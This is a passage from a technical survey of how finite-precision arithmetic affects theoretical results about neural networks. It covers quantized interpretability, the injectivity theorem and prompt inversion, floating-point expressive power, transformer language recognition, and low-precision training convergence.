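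Zhou and colleagues argue that these are different kinds of failure. In signal degradation, the network carries out the same steps with noisier results, while in computation collapse, its parts stop working. The table compares the two on facts that the 4-bit model got wrong.

| Measurement | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the right answer among all tokens | typically in the top few | in the thousands |
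| Similarity of feed-forward outputs to the originals (1 is identical in direction) | about 0.8 | near 0 |
| Overlap of the 50 main activation directions with the originals | above 0.8 | near 0 |
| Effect of inserting a correct activation early on | raises the right answer's probability | almost none |

The last row comes from activation patching. Zhou and colleagues ran the 16-bit and quantized models on the same prompt, copied one activation from the 16-bit model into the quantized one, and then completed the quantized model's run. At 4 bits, copying the early-layer activation at the end of the subject ("France") helped restore the answer, so the later layers could still use a good activation, but at 2 bits they could not.

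The damage at 2 bits also starts in the first layers. When Zhou and colleagues quantized only the first two of Llama's 32 layers to 2 bits, accuracy fell to 42% on facts that the model got right with every layer at 4 bits. The remaining 30 layers, still at 16 bits, could not recover the other 58%.

Signal degradation seems to be repairable without retraining. Keeping Llama's first two layers at 8 bits recovered 68% of the facts lost at 4 bits, and amplifying the output of its most confident layer raised this to 75%. Similar repairs on three other models recovered between 64% and 81%, but comparable repairs failed at 2 bits. These rates probably overstate how well the method works, because they cover only facts that one particular 4-bit model got wrong, and some of those were near misses that a different rounding of the weights might also have fixed.

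Findings about which layers and positions matter for recalling a fact have a decent chance of carrying over at 4 bits. This is compatible with Duan's low survival rates. Different models and quantization methods explain part of the gap, but the studies also measured different things. The 50 main directions carry more than 90% of the activations' energy, so they can stay in place while hundreds of weak features are lost in the noise. Zhou and colleagues' evidence mostly concerns factual recall, and they quantized only the weights.

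### A theorem about internal states

Interpretability findings can also be mathematical theorems. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that a transformer almost surely gives every prompt a different internal state. By state they mean the activation at the last token, which the model uses to predict the next one. A mapping like this, which never gives two different inputs the same output, is called injective. Two different prompts with the same state would be a collision.

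The theorem has these assumptions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer, the usual kind for language models, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length.
- All its components are real-analytic, which means very smooth. The GELU activation function qualifies, but ReLU doesn't.
- Its initial weights come from a continuous random distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

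The proof uses the squared distance between the states of two different prompts, as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so either it is zero for all weights or its zeros form a set of measure zero, like a curve on a sheet of paper, which has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one set of weights that separates the two prompts. Random initial weights therefore have probability zero of producing a collision. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the same holds for all pairs at once. Training doesn't create collisions either, because a gradient step can't map a region of weights with positive volume into a set with zero volume.

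"Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible" concludes that if a hidden state identifies the prompt, failing to read some fact about the prompt from that state doesn't mean the information is missing. The paper also introduces SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the hidden states at all its positions. SipIt tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first state, then does the same for each later token in order. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error.

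### What rounding does to the proof

The argument depends on there being no smallest gap between real numbers. A real number drawn at random between 1 and 4 has probability zero of being exactly 2, but a 1 in 256 chance of becoming 2 when rounded to BF16.

Such coincidences do happen in practice, as with the exact ties between TinyLlama's leading logits in BF16.

Every step of the proof fails for the deployed network. Rounding makes the smooth function piecewise constant, so it can be zero over a whole region. Rounded weights don't have a continuous distribution. The networks that BF16 can represent form a finite set, which has measure zero, so the theorem would still be true even if every one of them had a collision. A rounded training step can also map many sets of weights to the same one.

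von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, who extended the theorem to every layer, explicitly places low-precision training outside its scope. Nikolaou and colleagues themselves name quantization as a way to produce collisions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the result from internal states to the model's output probabilities, with the same caveat about finite precision.

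Collisions must exist among long prompts because there are more possible prompts than states. A state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, so it can take at most 2^65,536 values. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token contributes about 15.6 bits (2^15.6 is about 50,000), so possible prompts outnumber states beyond roughly 4,200 tokens. Many current models accept much longer prompts.

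Counting doesn't establish whether shorter prompts collide. It also doesn't show that any prompts a person might write collide, since almost all sequences of 4,200 tokens are gibberish. And it doesn't limit SipIt, which uses a separate state for each token, so the number of bits available to it grows with the prompt.

### Prompts that merge

A year before the theorem, Barbero, Banino and colleagues proved a seemingly opposite result in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024). If the influence of position fades with distance, a sequence and a copy of it with the last token repeated once more have final states that become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow.

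This is because attention computes weighted averages. In a much simplified version, the prompt is a 0 followed by n ones, and the state is the plain average, n / (n + 1).

| Number of ones | Exact average | Stored in BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.94444 | 0.9453125 |
| 18 | 0.94737 | 0.94921875 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.94921875 |

The exact averages always differ, as injectivity requires, but BF16 rounds the averages for 18 and 19 ones to the same value. In FP32, this first happens at about 4,100 ones.

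Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Gemma 7B by asking it to count the ones in a sequence. At about 50 ones, adding another changed the final state by an amount already near the limit of the machine's precision. The states stayed distinct over longer sequences when the digits varied. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well separated.

Both theorems are correct. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the distance between two states is almost surely nonzero, but they gave no lower bound on it, and a guarantee for the deployed network requires one.

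### Looking for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in six models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and other sources, and compared about 5 billion pairs of states. No pair came within 10^-6, the threshold for a collision. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 after the last.

This test can detect only severe merging. Among 5 billion pairs of random 32-bit strings, a collision would be likely, but with 40-bit strings there would almost certainly be none. A harder test on two models took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every possible next token to each. This produced more than 343 billion pairs per model, and none collided. Neither test targeted long runs of a repeated token, where Barbero and colleagues found that states merge.

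Quantizing the weights didn't produce collisions either. The table gives the smallest distance between final states for three models.

| Model | FP32 | 8-bit integer weights | FP4 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.274 | 6.597 | 2.281 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.136 | 2.692 | 1.748 |
| Phi-4-mini | 8.780 | 20.956 | 18.368 |

Nikolaou and colleagues write that quantization more than doubles the smallest distance, but in FP4 the increase is only 79% for Llama and 54% for Mistral. The larger distances also may not make the prompts easier to distinguish, because quantization may have changed the overall size of the states. SipIt recovered every token of 50 short prompts from FP4 versions of Llama and Mistral.

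Rounding the weights produces another network whose states can still be as finely spaced as before. Collisions become likely when the states themselves are coarse. Von Strauss tested this by recording the states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a large set of prompts and then rounding them. At 8 bits there were no collisions, but at 4 bits 1,713 pairs of prompts collided, mostly in the deeper layers. The method was crude, with a single scale per layer set by the largest activation. Von Strauss also rounded the states only after the run, so no rounding errors passed from layer to layer.

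Von Strauss also gives a condition that rules out collisions. Rounding to a grid with spacing s moves each of a state's d numbers by at most s / 2, so it moves the whole state by at most √d × s / 2. Two states can therefore merge only if their distance is at most √d × s. If m is the smallest distance between any two states in a set of prompts, no collision can occur in that set when

s < m / √d.

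For m = 0.62 and d = 4,096, the spacing must be below 0.0097. This condition is the injectivity theorem with a margin added, and it holds only for the measured prompts. Von Strauss compared the condition with the experiment using a distance that 1% of the prompts fell below, so the comparison doesn't prove that the closest prompts were safe.

Inverting a state also requires a margin. SipIt is guaranteed to work if the error in each state is less than half the smallest distance between the states for different next tokens. Changing the number format can cause an error that is large by this standard. Du and colleagues found that TinyLlama's BF16 and FP16 states were 0.002 apart at the start of the network and 0.92 apart at the end, which is more than the smallest distance of 0.62 in Llama-3.1-8B. The two models aren't directly comparable, but it is safer to recover a prompt using the same format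 that produced the states.

*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) cites the theorem to argue that any system that stores or quantizes internal states holds a "functionally lossless copy" of the user's text. The theorem doesn't support this for quantized states, and von Strauss's 4-bit collisions are counterexamples. The claim is still sound as a practical warning, because a few thousand collisions among a large set of prompts would leave most of the prompts identifiable.

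## What can a network made of finite-precision numbers compute?

The injectivity theorem concerns which inputs a transformer keeps distinct. Older theorems concern a more basic property, expressive power, which is the range of functions a network can compute.

The best known is the universal approximation theorem, which several researchers proved in different forms from 1989 on. Let f be any continuous function of inputs between 0 and 1, and let ε be any positive number, however small. If the activation function isn't a polynomial, there is a network g with one hidden layer such that

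|g(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x.

The theorem puts no limit on the number of neurons, and it assumes real-valued weights and exact arithmetic.

### Why the proof doesn't carry over

The statement is false for a deployed network, because the gaps between representable numbers limit how small the error can be. The BF16 number nearest to 1/3 is about 0.33398, so no BF16 network can get closer than 0.00065 to a function whose value is 1/3.

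The proofs also use numbers that a finite-precision format may not be able to represent. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points to a construction that multiplies a neuron's output by a large constant that depends on the target error. In floating point, that product can overflow.

Some constructions fail even on small, ordinary numbers. One proof relies on this little network for finding the smaller of two numbers:

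min(x, y) = ½ (ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)).

The first two terms give x + y, and the last two subtract the distance between x and y. Suppose x = 1 and y = 1/1024. In BF16, both 1 + 1/1024 and 1 − 1/1024 round to 1, so the network returns ½ (1 − 0 − 1 − 0) = 0 instead of the correct answer, 1/1024.

### Every function on a finite grid

Finite precision makes the problem easier in one respect. A 16-bit format has at most 65,536 values, so a function from BF16 numbers to BF16 numbers is a finite table. A network only has to reproduce that table, although it must do so using arithmetic that rounds.

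Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations*, proved this possible for networks that use ReLU or a step function (0 for negative inputs and 1 otherwise). Their version of the theorem is

|g(x) − f(x)| ≤ |f(x) − round(f(x))| + ε,

where the extra term is the unavoidable cost of storing the answer. They also showed that a network can memorize any n examples with a number of weights proportional to n, as in exact arithmetic. Their conditions cover BF16, FP16, FP32 and FP64 but exclude the 8-bit formats.

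A year later, *Floating-Point Neural Networks Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2025) removed the ε and extended the result to most activation functions in use. With sigmoid or tanh, a four-layer network can exactly match any function of finite floating-point inputs. With ReLU, GELU and several others, the result requires inputs smaller than an eighth of the format's largest number, or below 8,192 in FP16.

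This theorem covers FP8, but it treats E4M3 as an IEEE-style format with infinities and a maximum of 240, which differs slightly from the E4M3 on real chips. FP4 has too few fraction bits for the theorem to apply.

### What the activation function has to do

For any two different inputs, some weight and bias in the first layer must produce different activations. Otherwise, the later layers receive identical values and can't separate the inputs. Hwang, Park and colleagues call this condition distinguishability and show that the cosine function doesn't meet it when the range of inputs is wide enough.

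For example, a network that uses cosine activations in FP16 and takes inputs up to 8,000 cannot distinguish 0 from the smallest positive FP16 number, 0.00000006. Separating them takes a large weight, but a weight much above 8 makes the largest inputs overflow to infinity, and the cosine of infinity is "not a number". A weight of 8 leaves the two inputs only 0.0000005 apart. After adding a bias, FP16 can register that difference only if the sum is close to zero, where every cosine rounds to 1.

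Distinguishability is necessary and nearly sufficient. The activation function must also be able to output exactly zero and some moderate value, such as 1, and the first layer must avoid overflow.

### Building the table out of rounding errors

The proof turns rounding into a tool. BF16 numbers between 128 and 256 are exactly 1 apart, so for x between 0 and 1 the expression

(x + 128) − 128

returns 0 when x is at most 0.5 and 1 when x is larger. Two additions have produced a step function. Hwang, Park and colleagues prove that a longer chain of additions can put the step between any two neighbouring numbers and can send the two sides to almost any pair of values.

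The network then works as a lookup table. For each possible input z, it combines a step up at z with a step down just after z in every coordinate, producing a neuron that is nonzero only when the input is exactly z. The last layer multiplies each neuron's output by weights that produce f(z) and adds the results. The neurons for all other inputs contribute zero, so they don't change the sum.

Such a table is impractically large. Even if each pixel of a 784-pixel image could only be black or white, the table would need about 10^236 entries, one for each possible image. A cleverer design would not help much. A network with K weights of b bits each has at most 2^(bK) settings, while there are about 2^(bN) functions from N possible inputs to b-bit outputs, so a network that can be set to any of these functions needs at least about N weights. Over the real numbers, the required size also grows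 exponentially with the number of input variables.

Rounding can also increase the size of the smallest adequate network. Park, Park and Hwang report in *On Minimum Depth and Width of Floating-Point Neural Networks* that some networks that look simple in theory need a larger or more complicated design on real hardware, depending on which values the inputs can take.

### A network without an activation function

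A network with no activation function, or with the identity function in its place, can normally compute only affine functions, meaning weighted sums plus a constant. This is because each layer is affine, and a chain of affine functions is still affine. No affine function computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. Every affine function f of two inputs satisfies f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0), but for XOR the left side is 0 and the right side is 2.

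In BF16, two layers without any activation function are enough:

h1 = a + b,

h2 = 0.4a + 0.4b + 128,

output = h1 − 2 × h2 + 256.

| a, b | h1 | h2 before rounding | h2 in BF16 | Output in BF16 | Output in exact arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 128 | 128 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 128.4 | 128 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 128.4 | 128 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 128.8 | 129 | 0 | 0.4 |

Rounding h2 acts as the missing activation function. However, the weights work for only one order of addition. If the machine starts h2 at 128 and rounds after adding each 0.4, both 0.4s are rounded away, and the last row gives 2.

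Both 2025 papers prove that networks with the identity activation can represent every function on their stated domains. As a corollary, Hwang, Lee and colleagues show that any program that always halts and turns finite floating-point numbers into floating-point numbers has an equivalent that uses only additions, multiplications and constants. This holds even if the original program contains loops and conditionals.

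Rounding can also destroy expressive power. Hwang, Lee and colleagues describe an activation function that is constant across the whole range of the floating-point format and rises only beyond it. In exact arithmetic, networks with this function can approximate any continuous function. In floating point, every finite input to a neuron falls in the flat part, and universal approximation fails.

These proofs assume left-to-right addition and perfectly rounded activation functions. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) extends the analysis to other orders and to activation functions with small errors.

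### A linear network that learned to use underflow

OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes a trained network that exploits the same kind of effect, but through underflow instead of ordinary rounding. Let m be the smallest normal FP32 number, about 10^-38. TensorFlow, the software library used in the experiment, flushed results smaller than m in magnitude to zero in everything except matrix multiplication. The exact value of 2.5m − 1.6m + m is 1.9m, but (2.5m − 1.6m) + m gave m because the 0.9m in brackets was flushed to zero, and (−1.6m + m) + 2.5m gave 2.5m because the −0.6m was.

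The network classified MNIST digits using three layers of weights and no activation function. Ordinary training by backpropagation, which uses calculus to find how each weight affects the error, reached 92% accuracy on the test images. Backpropagation treats the network as linear, so it does not account for the flushing.

OpenAI then scaled the activations down to the region around m and trained with evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights and moves towards the ones that help. Training accuracy rose from 94% to over 99%, and test accuracy rose to 96.7%. The learned weights are probably useless on a system that keeps subnormal numbers, because the gap they rely on would be much smaller.

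### Networks that interval arithmetic can verify exactly

Robustness proofs raise another question about expressive power. Hwang, Lee and colleagues note that ordinary networks exceed 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the best provably robust ones remain below 63%. Perhaps networks that a verifier can handle cannot express a good classifier.

Simple interval arithmetic usually gives ranges that are too wide. But Hwang, Lee and colleagues proved that for any target function on inputs between −1 and 1, there is a floating-point network that computes the rounded target and for which interval arithmetic gives exact ranges. For every box of inputs, the computed interval runs from the network's smallest output to its largest. Over the reals, this is impossible even for some simple continuous functions, although networks can come arbitrarily close.

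Therefore, if a robust classifier exists in any form, some floating-point network makes the same predictions, and interval arithmetic can prove that network robust. The intervals follow the machine's own rounding and order of addition, so the proof applies to the deployed network. The general theorem requires at least five exponent bits and three fraction bits, but for ReLU networks the result also holds in both FP8 formats.

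The theorem rules out one explanation for the accuracy gap. It doesn't give anyone a better network, because the construction is again a table with an entry for every possible input.

### Transformers that notice the order of their inputs

Without position information, shuffling a transformer's tokens should only shuffle its outputs, but rounding breaks this symmetry because the sums in the attention layers depend on the order of the tokens. The smallest example that Park, Park and Hwang use needs three numbers, here in BF16:

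| Order | BF16 total |
|---|---|
| 1.0078125 + 1.015625 + 1.015625 | 3.046875 |
| 1.015625 + 1.0078125 + 1.015625 | 3.046875 |
| 1.015625 + 1.015625 + 1.0078125 | 3.03125 |

The exact total is 3.0390625. The next layer can use the computed total to detect whether the smaller number came last. A transformer that makes this comparison for every set of three tokens can recover the whole order, except for which of the first two tokens came first. Adding from left to right always leaves that ambiguity, because a + b and b + a round to the same number.

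Park, Park and Hwang proved that if all the tokens are different, the transformer can represent every function that is unaffected by the order of the first two tokens. With exact real numbers, it could represent only functions that respect every reordering of the tokens.

Transformers usually encode position by adding a position vector to each token. In exact arithmetic this loses no information, since subtracting the vector recovers the token. In floating point, adding any nonzero number makes some different inputs equal. For example, 0 + 1 and 1/1024 + 1 are both 1 in BF16. Park, Park and Hwang suggest giving the position its own coordinate instead, which allows the transformer to represent every function of the sequence.

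### Sums that stop growing

Long inputs cause the opposite problem. A BF16 program that counts by repeatedly adding 1 is correct up to 256. The next BF16 number is 258, so 257 is halfway between the two, and the tie-breaking rule rounds it down to 256. The total stays at 256 however many more ones the program adds.

Adding a slightly larger number, 1.0078125, lets the total grow past 256. The sum 256 + 1.0078125 is just over halfway between 256 and 258, so it rounds up to 258. The total then keeps growing in steps of 2 until it stops at 512, after 383 additions.

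Attention has to count the copies of a token in a sequence in much this way. For a format with m stored fraction bits, Park, Park and Hwang proved that transformers can represent every function with the shuffling symmetry on sequences of up to 6 × 2^m − 2 tokens. For sequences of 9 × 2^m tokens or more, some of these functions cannot be represented by a transformer of any size.

| Format | Adding ones stops at | All symmetric functions up to | Some out of reach from |
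|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 (E5M2) | 8 | 22 tokens | 36 tokens |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 16 | 46 | 72 |
| BF16 | 256 | 766 | 1,152 |
| FP16 | 2,048 | 6,142 | 9,216 |
| FP32 | 16,777,216 | 50,331,646 | 75,497,472 |

The first limit is twice 383 in BF16 because the transformer can use the total length. If only one kind of token has a count too large for its counter, subtracting all the other counts from the length gives the missing count.

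No BF16 transformer of this kind can determine whether the number of "a"s in a 1,152-token sequence is even. Every sum in the attention layer is the same for 384 copies of "a" followed by 768 copies of "b" as for 383 copies of "a" followed by 769 of "b", even though the first sequence has an even number of "a"s and the second has an odd number.

These limits assume that the machine adds from left to right and rounds to the stated format after each addition. Keeping the running total in FP32, as many chips do, should raise the limit for BF16 inputs far above 1,152 tokens. Adding in pairs also helps. Two ones make 2, two twos make 4, and a BF16 program can reach 1,024 this way without error.

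Rounding can remove one ability and add another. *Expressive Power of Graph Transformers via Logic* (Ahvonen, Funk and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers that read graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. Over the reals, these transformers can tell whether more points have label p than label q. They can't tell whether at least ten points have label p, because attention takes averages, and averages stay the same when every point is duplicated. With floating-point numbers, underflow lets the transformers count up to a fixed number, but they can no longer compare two counts that may be arbitrarily large.

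### How the assumed precision changes the answer

When a network's input can be a string of any length, theorists describe the network's power by the languages it can recognize. A language here is a set of strings, and a network recognizes it by answering yes for strings in the set and no for all others. Which languages a network can recognize depends heavily on how many bits each number has.

| Precision | Network | Example of a language it can recognize |
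|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | recurrent, with unlimited time | chess positions, on boards of any size, where White can force a win |
| Grows with the logarithm of the length | transformer | strings with more "a"s than "b"s |
| Fixed, up to the limit of its counters | LSTM | some number of "a"s followed by the same number of "b"s |
| Fixed | transformer without position information | strings with an "a", later a "b", and later still a "c" |

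A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a fixed set of numbers. Siegelmann and Sontag proved in the 1990s that such a network is Turing-complete if its numbers have unlimited precision, meaning it can carry out any computation a computer can. Their method stores a stack of symbols in the digits of one number. The base-4 digits 1 and 3 stand for two symbols, and putting a symbol on the stack means dividing the number by 4 and adding 1/4 or 3/4. Each symbol takes two more bits, so FP32 has room for 12 symbols and BF16 for 4, after which rounding erases the oldest ones.

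With a fixed number of bits, a recurrent network has finitely many states, so it is a finite automaton and can't count without limit. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav argued in 2018 that recurrent designs still differ in their practical ability to count. An LSTM, a common recurrent design, has a memory cell that can grow by 1 at each step, so it can count the "a"s and then count back down. Designs that squeeze every value into a bounded range, such as the GRU, have no such counter. An FP32 counter works up to 16,777,216, which is enough for most strings anyone would test.

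Merrill and Sabharwal let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the input length, just enough to store a count of the tokens. According to Ahvonen and colleagues' summary of the result, first-order logic with majority quantifiers is an upper bound for such transformers, so anything they can recognize can be described using "and", "or", "not", "for some position", "for all positions" and "for most positions". Counting a million tokens takes about 20 bits. FP32 has 24 significant bits, so this idealization is reasonable for a transformer that adds in FP32, but BF16 has too few bits for inputs longer than a few hundred tokens.

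*Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) answers this question for fixed-precision transformers that have no position information and let each token attend only to earlier ones. They recognize exactly the languages describable with "this symbol is an a", "and", "not" and "at some earlier position". These form a small fragment of temporal logic, a logic for statements about before and after.

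An equivalent description uses an automaton that never returns to a state after leaving it. Such an automaton can check whether a string begins with "a", because the first symbol determines the answer. It can't check whether the string ends with "a", because the answer may switch back and forth as it reads.

Fixed precision matters here because attention weights shrink as the string gets longer. In FP8 E4M3, attention spread equally over 1,024 tokens gives each token a weight of exactly half the smallest positive number, which rounds to zero. A layer checking for an earlier "a" would then miss them all if there were too many. Li and Cotterell get around this with a second layer. The first layer marks each "a" that has another "a" before it, but it can mark only a limited number before its attention weights round to zero. The second layer checks for these marks, which are few enough that their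 weights don't round to zero at any length.

### Arithmetic in low precision

*How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) compares low-precision and standard-precision transformers on adding two integers, adding many integers, and multiplying two integers. In theory and in experiments, standard-precision transformers could handle all three tasks, while low-precision transformers did well only at adding two integers.

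When someone adds two numbers by hand, no column totals more than 19, but when they multiply two 20-digit numbers, the middle column can reach 20 × 81 = 1,620 before any carrying. BF16 can represent every whole number up to 256 but only multiples of 8 between 1,024 and 2,048, so it would often get the last digit of that column's total wrong.

### What exists and what training finds

All these theorems are about whether suitable weights exist. Li and Cotterell also trained transformers and LSTMs in FP32 on strings of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on strings of 41 to 500. The table gives the accuracy of the best of 15 runs for some of the languages.

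| Language | Within the transformer's logic? | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the first symbol | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Depends on the last symbol | no | 64.8% | 100% |
| Matched brackets, nested at most one deep | no | 87.7% | 100% |
| Matched brackets, nested at most two deep | no | 83.4% | 100% |
| Parity (is a count odd or even?) | no | 52.1% | 100% |

The transformer scored 100% on all five languages that, according to the theory, it can recognize, and on none of the seven that it cannot. Li and Cotterell take this as strong support for their theorem, which predicted the results of training very well.

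But the mechanism in the proof can't explain the failures because, as Li and Cotterell say, the attention weights never vanish in FP32 at these lengths. Parity is also a symmetric function, so by Park, Park and Hwang's theorem an FP32 transformer can represent it for any single length up to about 50 million tokens. Their transformer has a slightly different design and may be enormous, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the most likely explanation is that weights that compute parity on 500 symbols exist, but training on short strings doesn't produce them.

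Training can also fall short on languages within reach. For one of the five, the average accuracy over the 15 runs was only 88.8%.

In OpenAI's linear network, the training method made the difference. Backpropagation and evolution strategies had the same functions available, because the format, library and layers were the same. Only evolution strategies found the useful ones, because backpropagation differentiates the network as if it used real arithmetic. *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* extends the existence results to gradients by showing that a floating-point network can have almost any desired outputs together with almost any desired computed gradients. This leaves open whether gradient descent would find such a network.

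## Does training in low precision behave as optimization theory says?

Optimization theory describes when training reaches good weights. Training works on a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its examples. The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each weight, and gradient descent moves the weights a little way downhill at every step:

new w = w − a × g,

where g is the gradient and a is the learning rate. In practice, g usually comes from a small random batch of examples, so it is a noisy estimate. Convergence theorems typically assume that g is correct on average, that the computer does the subtraction exactly, and that the noise therefore cancels over many steps. Finite precision puts each of these assumptions in doubt.

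### Correct gradients at representable weights

Programs compute gradients by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to one operation after another. The chain rule needs a slope for every operation, but ReLU has no slope at 0, where it bends. PyTorch and TensorFlow use 0 there, which can give a wrong answer even for a smooth function. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, cite the example

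ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

which is just x and has a slope of 1 everywhere. At x = 0, automatic differentiation returns 0.

Earlier theorems exclude such cases because automatic differentiation is correct "almost everywhere", meaning that the inputs where it fails have measure zero. As with the injectivity theorem, this guarantee doesn't cover the machine numbers, which also have measure zero, so automatic differentiation could fail at all of them. Lee and colleagues construct a program that computes x plus a constant, but for which automatic differentiation gives the wrong slope at every machine number.

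They replaced the argument with one that also works on a finite set. If every neuron has its own bias, automatic differentiation gives the correct gradient wherever the network has one. When a neuron's input is exactly 0, raising its bias switches the neuron on, and lowering it leaves the neuron off. The network can therefore have a single slope with respect to that bias only if small changes in the neuron's output don't affect the final result, so it doesn't matter which slope the program uses for ReLU at 0.

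At the remaining weight settings, the network has no gradient, and automatic differentiation returns a generalized one, which for a single ReLU at 0 can be any number from 0 to 1. These settings make up at most a fraction n/|M| of all settings, where n is the total number of bends in the activation functions and |M| is the number of values a weight can take. For a million ReLUs, this limit is about 0.02% in FP32. BF16 has so few values that the limit exceeds 100%, which makes it uninformative.

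Convolutional layers usually share one bias among many outputs, so the main theorem doesn't cover them. Lee and colleagues prove weaker results for such networks. Their analysis also restricts only the weights to machine numbers and assumes exact arithmetic, so it leaves out the rounding errors in a gradient computed in practice.

### Updates that vanish

Rounding can also erase updates, as it did for most of the weights in the unlearning experiments. When a BF16 weight is 1, round-to-nearest discards any increase below about 0.0039. A thousand updates of 0.001 should double the weight, but it stays at 1. The usual remedy is mixed-precision training, which does most of the arithmetic in 16 bits but uses extra memory to keep a master copy of the weights in FP32.

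Stochastic rounding needs no master copy. Each update of 0.001 has a 12.8% chance of raising the weight to the next BF16 number, which is 0.0078 higher, so the average increase is 0.001. After a thousand updates the weight is 2 on average, with a typical error of about 0.08.

That random error can slow training down. Ozkara, Yu and Park (2025), in *Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training*, give the example of a weight that has to move from 0 to 1 when no value in between can be represented. The first two updates are 1/2 each, and all later ones are tiny. Exact arithmetic takes two steps. Stochastic rounding takes one or two steps in three quarters of runs. In the rest, the weight is still at 0 after two steps and has only tiny updates left. If those are 0.001 each, it needs another 1,000 steps on average, which raises the average over all runs to about 250.

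Ozkara and colleagues also simulated a simple problem in which a weight had to move from 2 to 3 while the learning rate gradually fell. They used Adam, a common optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. FP32 took 4,600 steps, and BF16 with stochastic rounding took about 7,700 on average. Raising the minimum learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00005 reduced the BF16 average to about 4,600.

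Their theory points the same way. Gradient descent with stochastic rounding behaves, on average, as if the loss had an extra penalty. When the learning rate is very small, the penalty is roughly

1/4 × the sum over all weights of (gap between neighbouring values) × |slope|.

Lowering the learning rate further doesn't remove this penalty, and on a coarse grid it can make training stall. This may explain why earlier attempts, which reused the settings for mixed precision, produced somewhat worse models. With higher learning rates, Ozkara and colleagues trained language models of up to 6.7 billion parameters entirely in BF16. These models predicted text better than models trained in mixed precision, used 30% less memory and trained up to 1.54 times as fast. When several chips train copies of the same model, they all have to use the same random numbers to update the weights, or their weights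 will diverge.

Real chips also use a limited number of random bits for stochastic rounding, so the rounded values aren't exactly correct on average. El Arar and colleagues report that a sum of n terms needs only about half log2(n) random bits, or 10 bits for a million terms. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips use 16 random bits when they round FP32 to BF16.

### How much noise gradient descent tolerates

Rounding the gradients themselves weakens the convergence theorem but doesn't destroy it, at least for simple losses. Yun (2025), in *SGD Convergence under Stepsize Shrinkage in Low-Precision Training*, models a low-precision gradient as q × g plus noise that averages zero. The factor q is at most 1, because small gradients tend to round to zero. With a constant learning rate a, the expected distance from the minimum loss after k − 1 steps is at most

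B + (1 − a × c × q)^(k−1) × (initial distance − B), where B = a × L × M / (2 × c × q).

Here L and c are upper and lower limits on the curvature of the loss, and M measures the noise, including quantization noise. (A constant that equals 1 for unbiased gradients is left out.) If q is 0.8, the second term shrinks about 20% more slowly, and the error floor B is 25% higher for the same noise. If the learning rate falls in proportion to 1/k, the distance still goes to zero.

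The proof requires c to be positive, so the loss must be shaped like a bowl with a single minimum. Neural network losses don't have this shape. The proof also requires the quantization noise to average zero, which round-to-nearest doesn't ensure.

Chmiel, Fishman and colleagues (2025), in *FP4 All the Way*, asked when FP4 gradients become too noisy to be useful. Let r be the typical size of a gradient's components divided by the standard deviation of their quantization noise. If the loss curves equally in every direction, then the best possible step achieves

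r² / (1 + r²)

of the progress that a noise-free gradient would. More noise hurts most when r is √3, about 1.73, and Chmiel and colleagues treat this as the threshold below which FP4 training loses its effectiveness. The formula describes a gradual decline, however. At the threshold, a well-chosen step still makes 75% of the noise-free progress. A step size chosen without regard to the noise does worse, achieving only 1 − 1/r². The table compares both formulas with their simulation of a simple quadratic loss.

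| r | Best step for this noise | Best step without noise | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.46 | 92% | 92% | close to full precision |
| 1.73 | 75% | 67% | slower |
| 0.87 | 43% | loss rises | stalled |

Gradients tend to shrink as training goes on, so the threshold matters most near the end. Chmiel and colleagues tested it on a 60-million-parameter language model by switching to more precise gradients after 1,000 steps. The model's loss immediately matched that of a full-precision model.

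### Errors that share a sign

Training can fail when rounding errors don't average out. In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Qiu and Yao (2025) investigated a failure that users had reported for more than two years. The loss suddenly exploded after several thousand steps of training GPT-2 in BF16 with flash attention, a fast method that computes attention in blocks.

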